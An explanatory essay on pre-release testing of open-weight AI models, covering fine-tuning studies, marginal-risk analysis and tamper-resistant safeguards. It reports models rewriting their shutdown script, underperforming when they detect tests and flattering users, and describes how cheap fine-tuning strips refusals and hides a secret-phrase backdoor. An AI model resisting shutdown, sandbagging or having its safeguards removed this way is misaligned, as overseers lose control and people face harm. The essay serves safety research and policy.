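# Testing an AI model before its weights are published, and why passing the tests does not make the release safe

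## What a test shows about a model, and what publishing the weights changes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output for a given input, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets their values by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge body of examples. This is the expensive step, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts its cost for a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without its developer's permission or knowledge.

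Before release, developers of advanced models test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for unwanted behaviour such as deceiving users. If the developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet, the system they use can be the same one the developer tested. But once the weights are published, people who download them can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further until it behaves quite differently from the model in the test report. Releasing the weights can therefore be dangerous even if the developer tested the model well and honestly reported reassuring results.

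### Around the model and inside it

A hosted system, which customers reach through the developer's website or programming interface, contains more than the model. Typically, one filter screens the customer's request for signs of harmful use, and another screens the model's answer before it reaches the customer. The developer may also watch for patterns of abuse and close the accounts responsible. All of this runs on the developer's servers, which is why the filters are called "server-side filters".

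Refusal training changes the weights themselves by training the model on further examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge.

Refusal training is one use of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning is an everyday technique, and Bengio and colleagues mention people who use it to adapt published models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. But safeguards added with a little extra training can be removed the same way. A small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

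Some developers host a model but let customers fine-tune it, and a few publish training data and code along with the weights. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep the data and training code private. For safety, the important distinction is whether the weights can be downloaded. Until they can be, a developer can still update filters, revoke access, watch usage or shut the model down, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The developer can do none of these once the weights are downloadable.

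### Capability, propensity and two ways for a test to mislead

A capability test measures what a model can do. The tester sets tasks, such as laboratory troubleshooting questions, and scores the answers. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The tester sets up a situation in which the model could deceive someone or get round an instruction, and counts how often it does. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made this distinction in a risk policy of December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in Yicai, reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to.

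Propensity and capability are easy to confuse in practice. If a model trained to refuse dangerous requests declines one during a test, the tester records a zero. That zero measures the model's propensity to answer, but someone who takes it as a measure of capability will conclude that the model doesn't know the answer.

Misreadings of this kind are failures of testing integrity, which is whether a test soundly measured the model and the property it is supposed to measure. Integrity can also fail if the test questions were in the model's training data, which inflates its score, or if the model detects a test and performs below its ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often.

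Deployment security means that protection against harm holds under the conditions in which people will actually use the model, including after they modify it. A test can have perfect integrity without showing whether the model has deployment security.

Developers draw much the same distinction, though not always in these words. According to the news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek lists the effectiveness of its protective measures as its own subject of evaluation, alongside capability and propensity, and assesses hosted service and published weights separately. Tse and colleagues use "safeguard durability" to mean whether safety training survives further training after release.

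### Three things a tester can test

To understand a claim that a model passed a test, a reader needs to know what the tester examined. It may have been the hosted system, with filters and monitoring in place; the bare weights, meaning the published parameters run as they are; or modified weights, meaning a version the tester made from the published parameters, usually by fine-tuning, to see what others could make of them.

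Testing a model with or without its provider's guardrails can change the result substantially. In late November 2026, Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 12% of the time with the guardrails active and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is one behaviour in one model, and the ratio may not be the same elsewhere. Both figures can be correct, because the 12% applies to the provider's service and the 40% to the model as first downloaded.

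Neither number covers modified weights. 刘 reports that DeepSeek now switches off its server-side guardrails to test every model it plans to publish. This is clearly better than testing the hosted system and assuming the result carries over, but it still tests only the unmodified weights.

Few developers have reported going further. In the March 2026 survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from deliberately harmful fine-tuning beforehand. Modified versions are worth testing even when no attacker is involved, because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and so can routine steps such as compressing a model to fit a smaller machine.

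### What changes on publication

Content filters are separate from the weights, so a developer can package one with a release but can't make users run it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such add-ons as trivial to disable. The institute, a government body, still recommends them because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give honest developers something to build on, but they can't be relied on to stop someone who wants to remove them.

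Publishing the weights lets other people alter the model itself. Casper and colleagues found that people had already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Hosted models can have this weakness too, since some developers sell fine-tuning as a service and researchers have used such services to strip safeguards from closed models. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast between open and hosted models is "less clean in practice", but the developer of a hosted model can still inspect the training data, refuse the job and withdraw the result.

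Once a model's weights are published, nobody can monitor its use centrally, so the developer can't see what people ask it, spot patterns of abuse or close abusers' accounts. A company that hosts its model can find misuse in its logs after launch and correct what the tests missed. Publishing the weights means giving up most of that evidence and relying on indirect signs, such as modified versions on public download sites, so the company depends almost entirely on its tests before release to find problems.

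Finally, a developer cannot recall weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month, which cannot be rolled back in this way. Hosting platforms can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still use and share it. Published weights therefore have to withstand attack methods that researchers invent years after the test.

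The same four changes also make open weights useful to independent researchers and to people who want to adapt a model or keep their data on their own computers.

### Why the test gives only a lower bound

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let C(M) be the dangerous capability that a user actually gets out of model M, on some fixed scale, with refusals counted as failures. Let b be a budget, in money, computing power, data and skill. Let R(M, b) be the set of all models that someone could make from M within that budget. The set includes M itself, since doing nothing costs nothing. It follows at once that

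C(M) ≤ the largest C(M′) for any M′ in R(M, b).

Deployment security depends on the most that the weights make possible, which Tse and colleagues call the "upper envelope". A test of the bare weights gives only a lower bound on it. If that lower bound is already above the level of danger that the developer will accept, the weights should stay private. If it is lower, the test does not settle whether to release them. This is one way to understand a remark that the machine learning professor David Krueger made to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, which Zhang quotes, that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

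An invented example shows how far apart the two sides can be. Suppose that

measured harm = rate of compliance × ability when complying.

If a refusal-trained model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and 60% of the answers it gives when it complies are useful, the measured harm is the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer, 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or about 1%. If someone then fine-tunes the refusals away so that the model complies 98% of the time, but teaches it nothing new, the same test gives 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588, or about 59%.

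| Invented model | Compliance | Ability when complying | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2% | 60% | about 1% |
| Refusals removed | 98% | 60% | about 59% |
| Refusals removed, some added skill | 98% | 70% | about 69% |

The tester who reported 1% was correct, but that figure is the product of how often the model complies and how often it succeeds when it does, so a low compliance rate hid the model's ability. Reporting the two rates separately would help, but the success rate is hard to measure on the model as published. It answers only two of a hundred harmful requests, which is too few to estimate a success rate. To learn how able the model is, the tester has to find a way to make it comply.

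The example also suggests what happens as models improve. If the compliance rates stay at 2% and 98% while ability rises from 20% to 90%, the published model's score rises from 0.4% to 1.8%, which hardly anyone would notice, while the stripped model's score rises from about 20% to about 88%. Real models are messier, but Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this "safety gap" between intact and stripped models widens with scale. They want developers to estimate it before training starts.

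*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives a formal version of the security condition. Under this version, the worst result over all attacks within a budget, and over all ways of putting the question, must stay below a threshold. The model's other skills must also survive nearly intact, which rules out the trivial solution of publishing a model with no useful skills.

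That condition has to include a budget, because someone with enough computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch. As Proud and Fram observe, no change to the weights can make recovering a capability impossible, only more expensive. A claim that an open-weight model is secure therefore means little until the developer says which attackers it is secure against and how much they would have to spend to succeed.

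The sensible figure for b is the budget of the most capable party likely to share its work. A figure based on the typical misuser, who has little money and no training in machine learning, would be too low. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and upload the result, and ordinary users then only have to download it. Under the same framework, the very largest models have some protection because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial hardware and expertise, which reduces the number of attackers. This protects much less once one attacker has published a modified copy and others have paid to host it.

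The UK AI Security Institute and Casper and colleagues conclude that testers need access to the weights and must try modifying them, because questioning the model from outside cannot test the other members of R(M, b). The best-known attempt is malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer retrains its own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release it. Tse and colleagues say that such simulated attacks give "tighter upper bounds" on the worst case. This overstates what the attacks show. Each one measures one more member of the set, so strictly it raises the lower bound, and it approximates the upper bound only if the testers were about as diligent and skilled as any later attacker. Testers cannot try every attack, if only because that would take too much computing power, and Casper and colleagues note that safeguards which hold against some kinds of tampering fail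 against others. Tse and colleagues recommend a safety margin, with developers treating an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than they would accept in a hosted one.

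## 2019 to 2023: developers test the model as shipped

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but at first published only the smallest. It worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It published the next two in May and August, and the largest in November.

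OpenAI described this "staged release" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Larger models tend to write better, so the company could watch how people used a small version before deciding whether to release the next. The delay also gave others time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a broad survey of large models, recommended using such periods for outside audits. It suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access over an unflattering report.

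OpenAI mostly gathered evidence about misuse by people. Its staff monitored online forums and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the participants showed little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of monitoring would miss state-backed groups. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75%, close to that for real *New York Times* articles.

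GPT-2 had no refusal training to remove, but one of OpenAI's partners, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, did test modified weights. Its researchers fine-tuned the model on four collections of extremist writing and found that the resulting models could produce text consistent with the ideology they were trained on. Fine-tuning also made the output harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI's release process therefore included some study of what outsiders could do with the weights. Meta's Llama 2 report, published four years later, included no comparable test.

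### A leak, then a release with safety scores

Meta first tried to control who received its weights, offering its LLaMA model in early 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. The following month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported. In 2022, Stability AI had planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A developer who leaves important tests for a later stage may therefore lose the chance to run them before the weights become public.

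In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 openly for research and commercial use. It came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each available as a base model and a chat model. The base model had been through only the first stage of training. The chat model, Llama 2-Chat, was trained further to hold conversations and decline harmful requests.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 350 people red-teamed the chat model, meaning that they tried to provoke it into harmful behaviour so that Meta could fix it. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta measured progress by the number of successful attacks a tester could write per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the 7-billion-parameter model. Meta held back a fourth size, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to red-team that model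 sufficiently.

For the main safety comparison, Meta gave about 2,000 adversarial prompts to its Llama 2-Chat models and to competitors such as ChatGPT. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety guidelines. Llama 2-Chat did as well as the other models or better. Touvron and colleagues warned that the prompts were limited, the ratings subjective and the guidelines probably biased towards Meta's own models. They also noted that one competitor, Falcon, gave very short answers, which made it less likely to produce unsafe text but also less helpful.

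These scores measured the chat model's propensity to produce harmful text. Meta also tested whether its models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, which is closer to a capability test. It gave no figures and called the findings "marginal" and "mitigated". If the mitigation was more refusal training, someone could remove it by fine-tuning the model.

Readers of the same paper had two other reasons to be cautious. Meta had chosen not to filter the base model's training data aggressively, partly because a model trained on hate speech is better at detecting it. On a standard test of toxic language, the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat model. Meta published both models and advised people who used the base model to add their own safeguards.

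Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had tried to tune the Llama 2-Chat models to avoid subjects such as bioterrorism and to "diminish any capabilities they might have offered". Their safety scores measure only whether the models avoided such subjects, not whether the capabilities were diminished. They also suggested that, based on human ratings of helpfulness and safety, Llama 2-Chat might be a suitable substitute for closed models. *HarmBench* (2024), a comparison of automated prompt attacks by other researchers, treated the chat models as a strong baseline and found them the most robust models against many of the attacks it tried. It is fair to call the models well defended if an attacker can only write prompts, but anyone who downloaded Llama 2 could also retrain it.

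### The fine-tuning studies of October 2023

Three months after the release, three research groups reported what retraining did.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, including two sizes of Llama 2-Chat. They used 100 harmful examples and less than one hour on a single graphics processor (GPU). Meta had spent 368,640 GPU hours on the first stage of training the larger Llama model, which has 13 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful questions, and both Llama models scored 0%. Afterwards, every model gave harmful answers to between 98% and 99.5%. With only 50 examples, the larger Llama model reached 93%.

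In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to fine-tune the largest version, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 and the fine-tuned one refused 5. On another test, the unmodified Llama models still refused between 35% and 55% of requests when a simple prompt trick was used. The difference between the results of fine-tuning and prompting is a rough measure of how much a prompt-only test can understate what someone with the weights can do. Lermen and colleagues noted that Meta's paper described its red teaming in detail without discussing the threat from fine-tuning, and urged developers to assess that threat before releasing weights.

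In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared an open-weight model with a hosted one. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2-Chat themselves and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They wrote 330 harmful requests based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

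| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Llama 2-Chat 7B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a harmless dataset | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, a harmless dataset | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The results in the lower half of the table are in some ways more troubling, because nobody was trying to attack the model. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may overwrite some of what the model learned in safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training to refuse. They give the example of a company that turns a chat model into a tutor for schoolchildren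 and trusts the original developer's safety work. The company's fine-tuning could weaken the model's refusals without anyone noticing.

### What refusal training leaves in place

Many researchers concluded from these results that refusal training suppresses a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. The main argument is that a hundred examples are far too few to teach a model how to write malware, commit fraud and compose propaganda, so a model that can do these things after such brief training must have learned how earlier.

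Yang and colleagues left illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of their fine-tuning data, then tested their models on all three. They fine-tuned only in English, yet Llama 2-Chat then gave harmful answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. General ability hardly changed. The larger Llama model's average over six standard tests fell from 55.8 to 55.1, as one would expect if fine-tuning had changed little besides the model's willingness to answer. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training of this kind makes "relatively surface-level changes".

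The three studies show that someone with the weights could cheaply remove a model's refusals. How much that mattered depended on what the model knew, and the studies do not show that the models of 2023 were very dangerous. They mainly measured whether a model would answer, and the answer could still be useless. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that their scoring did not account for how much harm an answer could do in practice, and Lermen and colleagues thought the scope for misusing current models was limited. None of the three groups tried to teach a model a dangerous skill that it lacked.

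### The reply from hosted fine-tuning

Defenders of open weights can point to the table's results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI never published that model's weights, yet fine-tuning on ten examples damaged its safeguards more than Llama's. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses this result to argue that restricting the release of weights misses the real weakness, which exists wherever customers can fine-tune a model.

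The parallel is a good one as far as the attack goes, and the host's defences in 2023 were poor. OpenAI screened customers' training data, but to the knowledge of Qi and colleagues their attacks never set off its checks. They tried some stronger measures:

- GPT-4, used as a screener, caught all 100 of their openly harmful examples. It caught none of a subtler set of ten, which did almost as much damage.
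- Mixing 100 examples of safe behaviour into the harmful training data brought the rate of the worst answers down from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.
- Testing each customer's finished model would catch crude attacks. But they also built a model that scored only 4.2% on the normal test and 63.3% when requests contained a secret phrase.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reply that a host can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke the result, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. The claim about detection looks optimistic given the results above, but the point about revoking is sound. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them. OpenAI could then tighten its service for every customer, but Meta could not change the copies of Llama 2 already in circulation.

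### After 2023

The models in these experiments are weak by current standards, but the attack became cheaper as models improved. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models, in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and newer methods cut the time to 30 minutes. The changes fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

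Developers were slow to publish results from harmful fine-tuning tests. The 2024 safety reports on Llama 3 and Google's Gemma models appear to have left out such tests, as Llama 2's had, since Casper and colleagues knew of no such results from a frontier open-weight developer before gpt-oss.

The basic finding still stood in 2026. Gomes cites 2025 work by the UK AI Security Institute that removed safeguards in minutes with a few dozen examples. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have begun to adopt techniques meant to help models resist harmful retraining, but they list the techniques' real-world effectiveness as a key gap in the evidence. Models have also become much more capable, and in February 2026 the same report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. It advises developers to run the tests they would run on a closed model, then further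 tests that account for fine-tuning.

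## 2024: comparing with models already available, and safeguards meant to survive retraining

By the end of 2023, researchers had shown that anyone with a chat model's weights could remove its refusals for less than $200. In 2024, some researchers responded by asking how much this mattered, since a model without refusals adds little danger if people can already do the same harm with a search engine or an older model. Others tried to build safeguards that would survive retraining.

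### Marginal risk in six steps

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The group had 25 members, mostly academics, with some from companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. They defined marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available.

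Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out and who would do it, since a lone hacker and a government have very different resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical ones, such as spam filters, and legal ones, such as laws against distributing child abuse images.
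4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds nothing, and spam filters catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. But a model may also make a new kind of harm possible, or produce so much harmful material that the existing defences can't cope.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, including with the help of open models.
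6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. In the first, an attacker uses a model to find weaknesses in software automatically. Attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for this for years, and defenders have better access to their own systems. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded at this with open models, and judged the marginal risk to be low.

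The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 such images of women. Open image models made the problem worse because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, share the result with others who had no technical skill, and run it on a laptop or phone. There were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable and the defences weak, so their framework does not always support publishing the weights.

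They also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said these six studies were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. On biological weapons, they cited two experiments from early 2024 in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

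### Why compare at all

The basic argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that people who want to do harm will use the best tool they can get. If they can already download a model that is just as dangerous, withholding a second one protects nobody and deprives researchers and small companies of a model they could have studied or adapted. A standard that ignored the alternatives would also rule out search engines and university libraries, since both contain information that could help someone build a weapon.

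The notation from the first section makes the comparison exact. Let W(M, b) be the largest C(M′) for any M′ in R(M, b), which is the most dangerous capability that someone with budget b could get out of model M by modifying it. Let A(b) be the most that the same person could already get from everything else available. Then

marginal increase = max(0, W(M, b) − A(b)).

If W(M, b) is no higher than A(b), publishing M gives this person nothing new. Capability is only one part of risk, and the six steps also cover defences, but the formula shows what a developer has to measure. Both terms refer to models after modification. If a developer compares its new model as shipped, with refusals intact, to an older model with its refusals removed, it will underestimate the marginal increase.

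The formula's result also depends heavily on what goes into A(b). The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging openness by marginal risk, and it counted closed models among the alternatives. If closed models count at full strength, a developer whose open model trails the best closed ones can always report a marginal increase of zero. But a criminal doesn't get the full strength of a closed model, because the host filters requests and closes accounts. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that those protections work. A fair comparison would require a separate test of what a determined misuser can extract from the hosted system.

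### The evidence in 2024 and since

The US government took a similar position in July 2024. An executive order had told the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote the report. According to Toh and Jain, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and respond as they became more capable.

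This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. The open models of early 2024 were weak by today's standards, and most of the documented harm came from image generators. But the six studies were incomplete, so although they did not establish that a risk existed, they did not show that it was small either. Two years later, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

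Some of the 2024 findings are also out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that AI agents can now find previously unknown weaknesses in software, the task for which Kapoor and colleagues had judged the marginal risk to be low. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes. Their assumptions included that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and that defenders would keep their better access to the latest tools. Their method still works, but its users have to redo the analysis for each generation of models.

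The two sides disagree most about what to do while the evidence is missing. Bengio and colleagues say that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. For open weights, waiting is the harder mistake to undo because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. The NTIA's advice to monitor and then act faces the same difficulty. Nobody can watch what people do with downloaded weights, so a government would mostly have to monitor what new models are able to do. If it found a problem, it could affect only the next release.

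But a developer that keeps its weights private for a year denies people the use of the model for that year, and Kapoor and colleagues are right that the decision should take this loss into account. They concede that their framework can't weigh it, because the framework compares risks with other risks and leaves out both the benefits of a release and the harm of holding back. They also acknowledge that it covers only known kinds of misuse, and that it can show that several companies need to coordinate but can't make them do so. They set aside scenarios in which AI systems take control.

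### Small steps add up

Another weakness of marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose experts agree on a scale of dangerous capability where 100 is the threshold for serious danger, and the best open model scores 60. Developers then publish a series of models, each scoring 5 points higher than the last, and everyone agrees that 5 points is not a significant increase.

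| Release | Best open model before | New model | Marginal increase | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| Fourth | 75 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| Seventh | 90 | 95 | 5 | 35 |
| Eighth | 95 | 100 | 5 | 40 |

The eighth release reaches the threshold, although none of the eight looked significant. Each developer correctly compared its model with the best one available, but each release raised the baseline for the next. In general, if the best open model starts at A, the threshold is T and each release adds d, open models reach the threshold after (T − A) / d releases, which here is (100 − 60) / 5 = 8. A stricter limit on each step only delays this. With steps of 2.5 points, it takes 16 releases.

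Equal increases in capability may also add different amounts of risk. Raising capability from 60 to 65 might help nobody, while raising it from 95 to 100 might let a novice finish a project that always failed before. A developer who looks only at the size of the increase would treat these as the same.

Bengio and colleagues accept the objection. They write that successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in risk even when each one seems acceptable by itself.

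Defenders of marginal risk can reply that society's defences also improve between releases. Companies fix their software, and governments can require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. In the example, these improvements would raise the threshold. If it rose by 2 points per release, the models would cross it at the fourteenth release, when they reach 130 and the threshold is 128. If it rose by 5 points per release, the models would never cross it. How strong the objection is therefore depends on whether defences improve as fast as open models do. The evidence on this is thin and not very encouraging. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to prepare society for AI misuse as uneven and largely untested, and cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

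The obvious remedy is an absolute limit that does not change when other developers publish models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI assessed both kinds of risk before releasing gpt-oss, comparing the model with existing ones and with the company's own danger threshold. Tse and colleagues weigh openness by its marginal risk but also set "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, and DeepSeek's policy of late 2026 sets a red line for publishing high-risk models.

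An absolute limit brings back the problem that marginal risk was meant to solve. Once one developer has published a model at 100, a second developer prevents very little by withholding its own model at 100. But marginal risk is a good argument only for publishing a model that matches those already available, not one that is even slightly more dangerous. In the example, all eight developers' models were more dangerous than any already available.

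### Training a model against simulated attacks

The comparison with existing models assumes that attackers will get everything they can out of the weights. Researchers from several universities and the Center for AI Safety tried to reduce W(M, b) itself by making dangerous capabilities much harder to recover. In August 2024, they presented a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024).

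At each step of fine-tuning, the training program measures the model's error, called the loss, on a batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. TAR searches for starting weights from which an attacker's fine-tuning steps make little progress. It adapts meta-learning, which is usually used to find starting weights from which a model will learn new tasks quickly.

The method begins with an ordinary safeguard, which can be easy to remove. To restrict knowledge about weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues used a form of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge. A model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, and this training pushes the lists for hazardous text towards random noise.

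Then comes a cycle that the program repeats 750 times. It takes the current weights and simulates attacks on them, each consisting of 64 steps of fine-tuning. It measures how well the safeguard has survived in the attacked version, then adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks will do less damage next time. Each adjustment also includes a correction to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. With θ standing for the weights, the goal is to find the θ that minimises

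λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · K(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. T is a loss that is low when the attacked model still fails on the dangerous material, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. K is low when the model handles ordinary text as well as before and represents it internally in much the same way. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and keeping ordinary ability. For knowledge about weapons, Tamirisa and colleagues gave resistance three or four times the weight of ordinary ability.

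The choice of T mattered. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They had more success with a version of T that rewards the model for being as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, and the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

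### What TAR withstood

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge close to hazardous information but don't ask for that information directly, on the assumption that a model without the related knowledge will also lack the hazardous information. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

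They then attacked the model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning that differed in their data and settings, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the results for biology. RMU and LLMU are two earlier unlearning methods.

| Safeguard | Ordinary ability | Dangerous knowledge before attack | Average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
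| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Before any attack, the older methods looked almost as good as TAR, but attacks brought back nearly all of the knowledge they were meant to remove. TAR kept the average score after attack much closer to chance, with averages of 27.1% in chemistry and 28.6% in cybersecurity.

This protection reduced the model's ordinary ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects, a serious disadvantage for a developer whose competitors publish models without such a safeguard. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model.

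Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who can change the weights freely but has far less computing power than it takes to train a model from scratch. They considered only attacks by fine-tuning, and reported that TAR held up less well against some forms of fine-tuning that need less computing power, and in some settings unlike those in its training. Still, they presented the results as the first demonstration that strong resistance might be possible, and expected that later work could easily fix the weaknesses.

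### Running the same attacks again

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which repeated the tests of TAR and an earlier safeguard called RepNoise. RepNoise also pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards noise. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama 2-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and his colleagues chose these two safeguards partly because their developers had said clearly which attackers they were meant to stop. They downloaded the protected models and mostly used attacks that the developers had claimed the safeguards could withstand.

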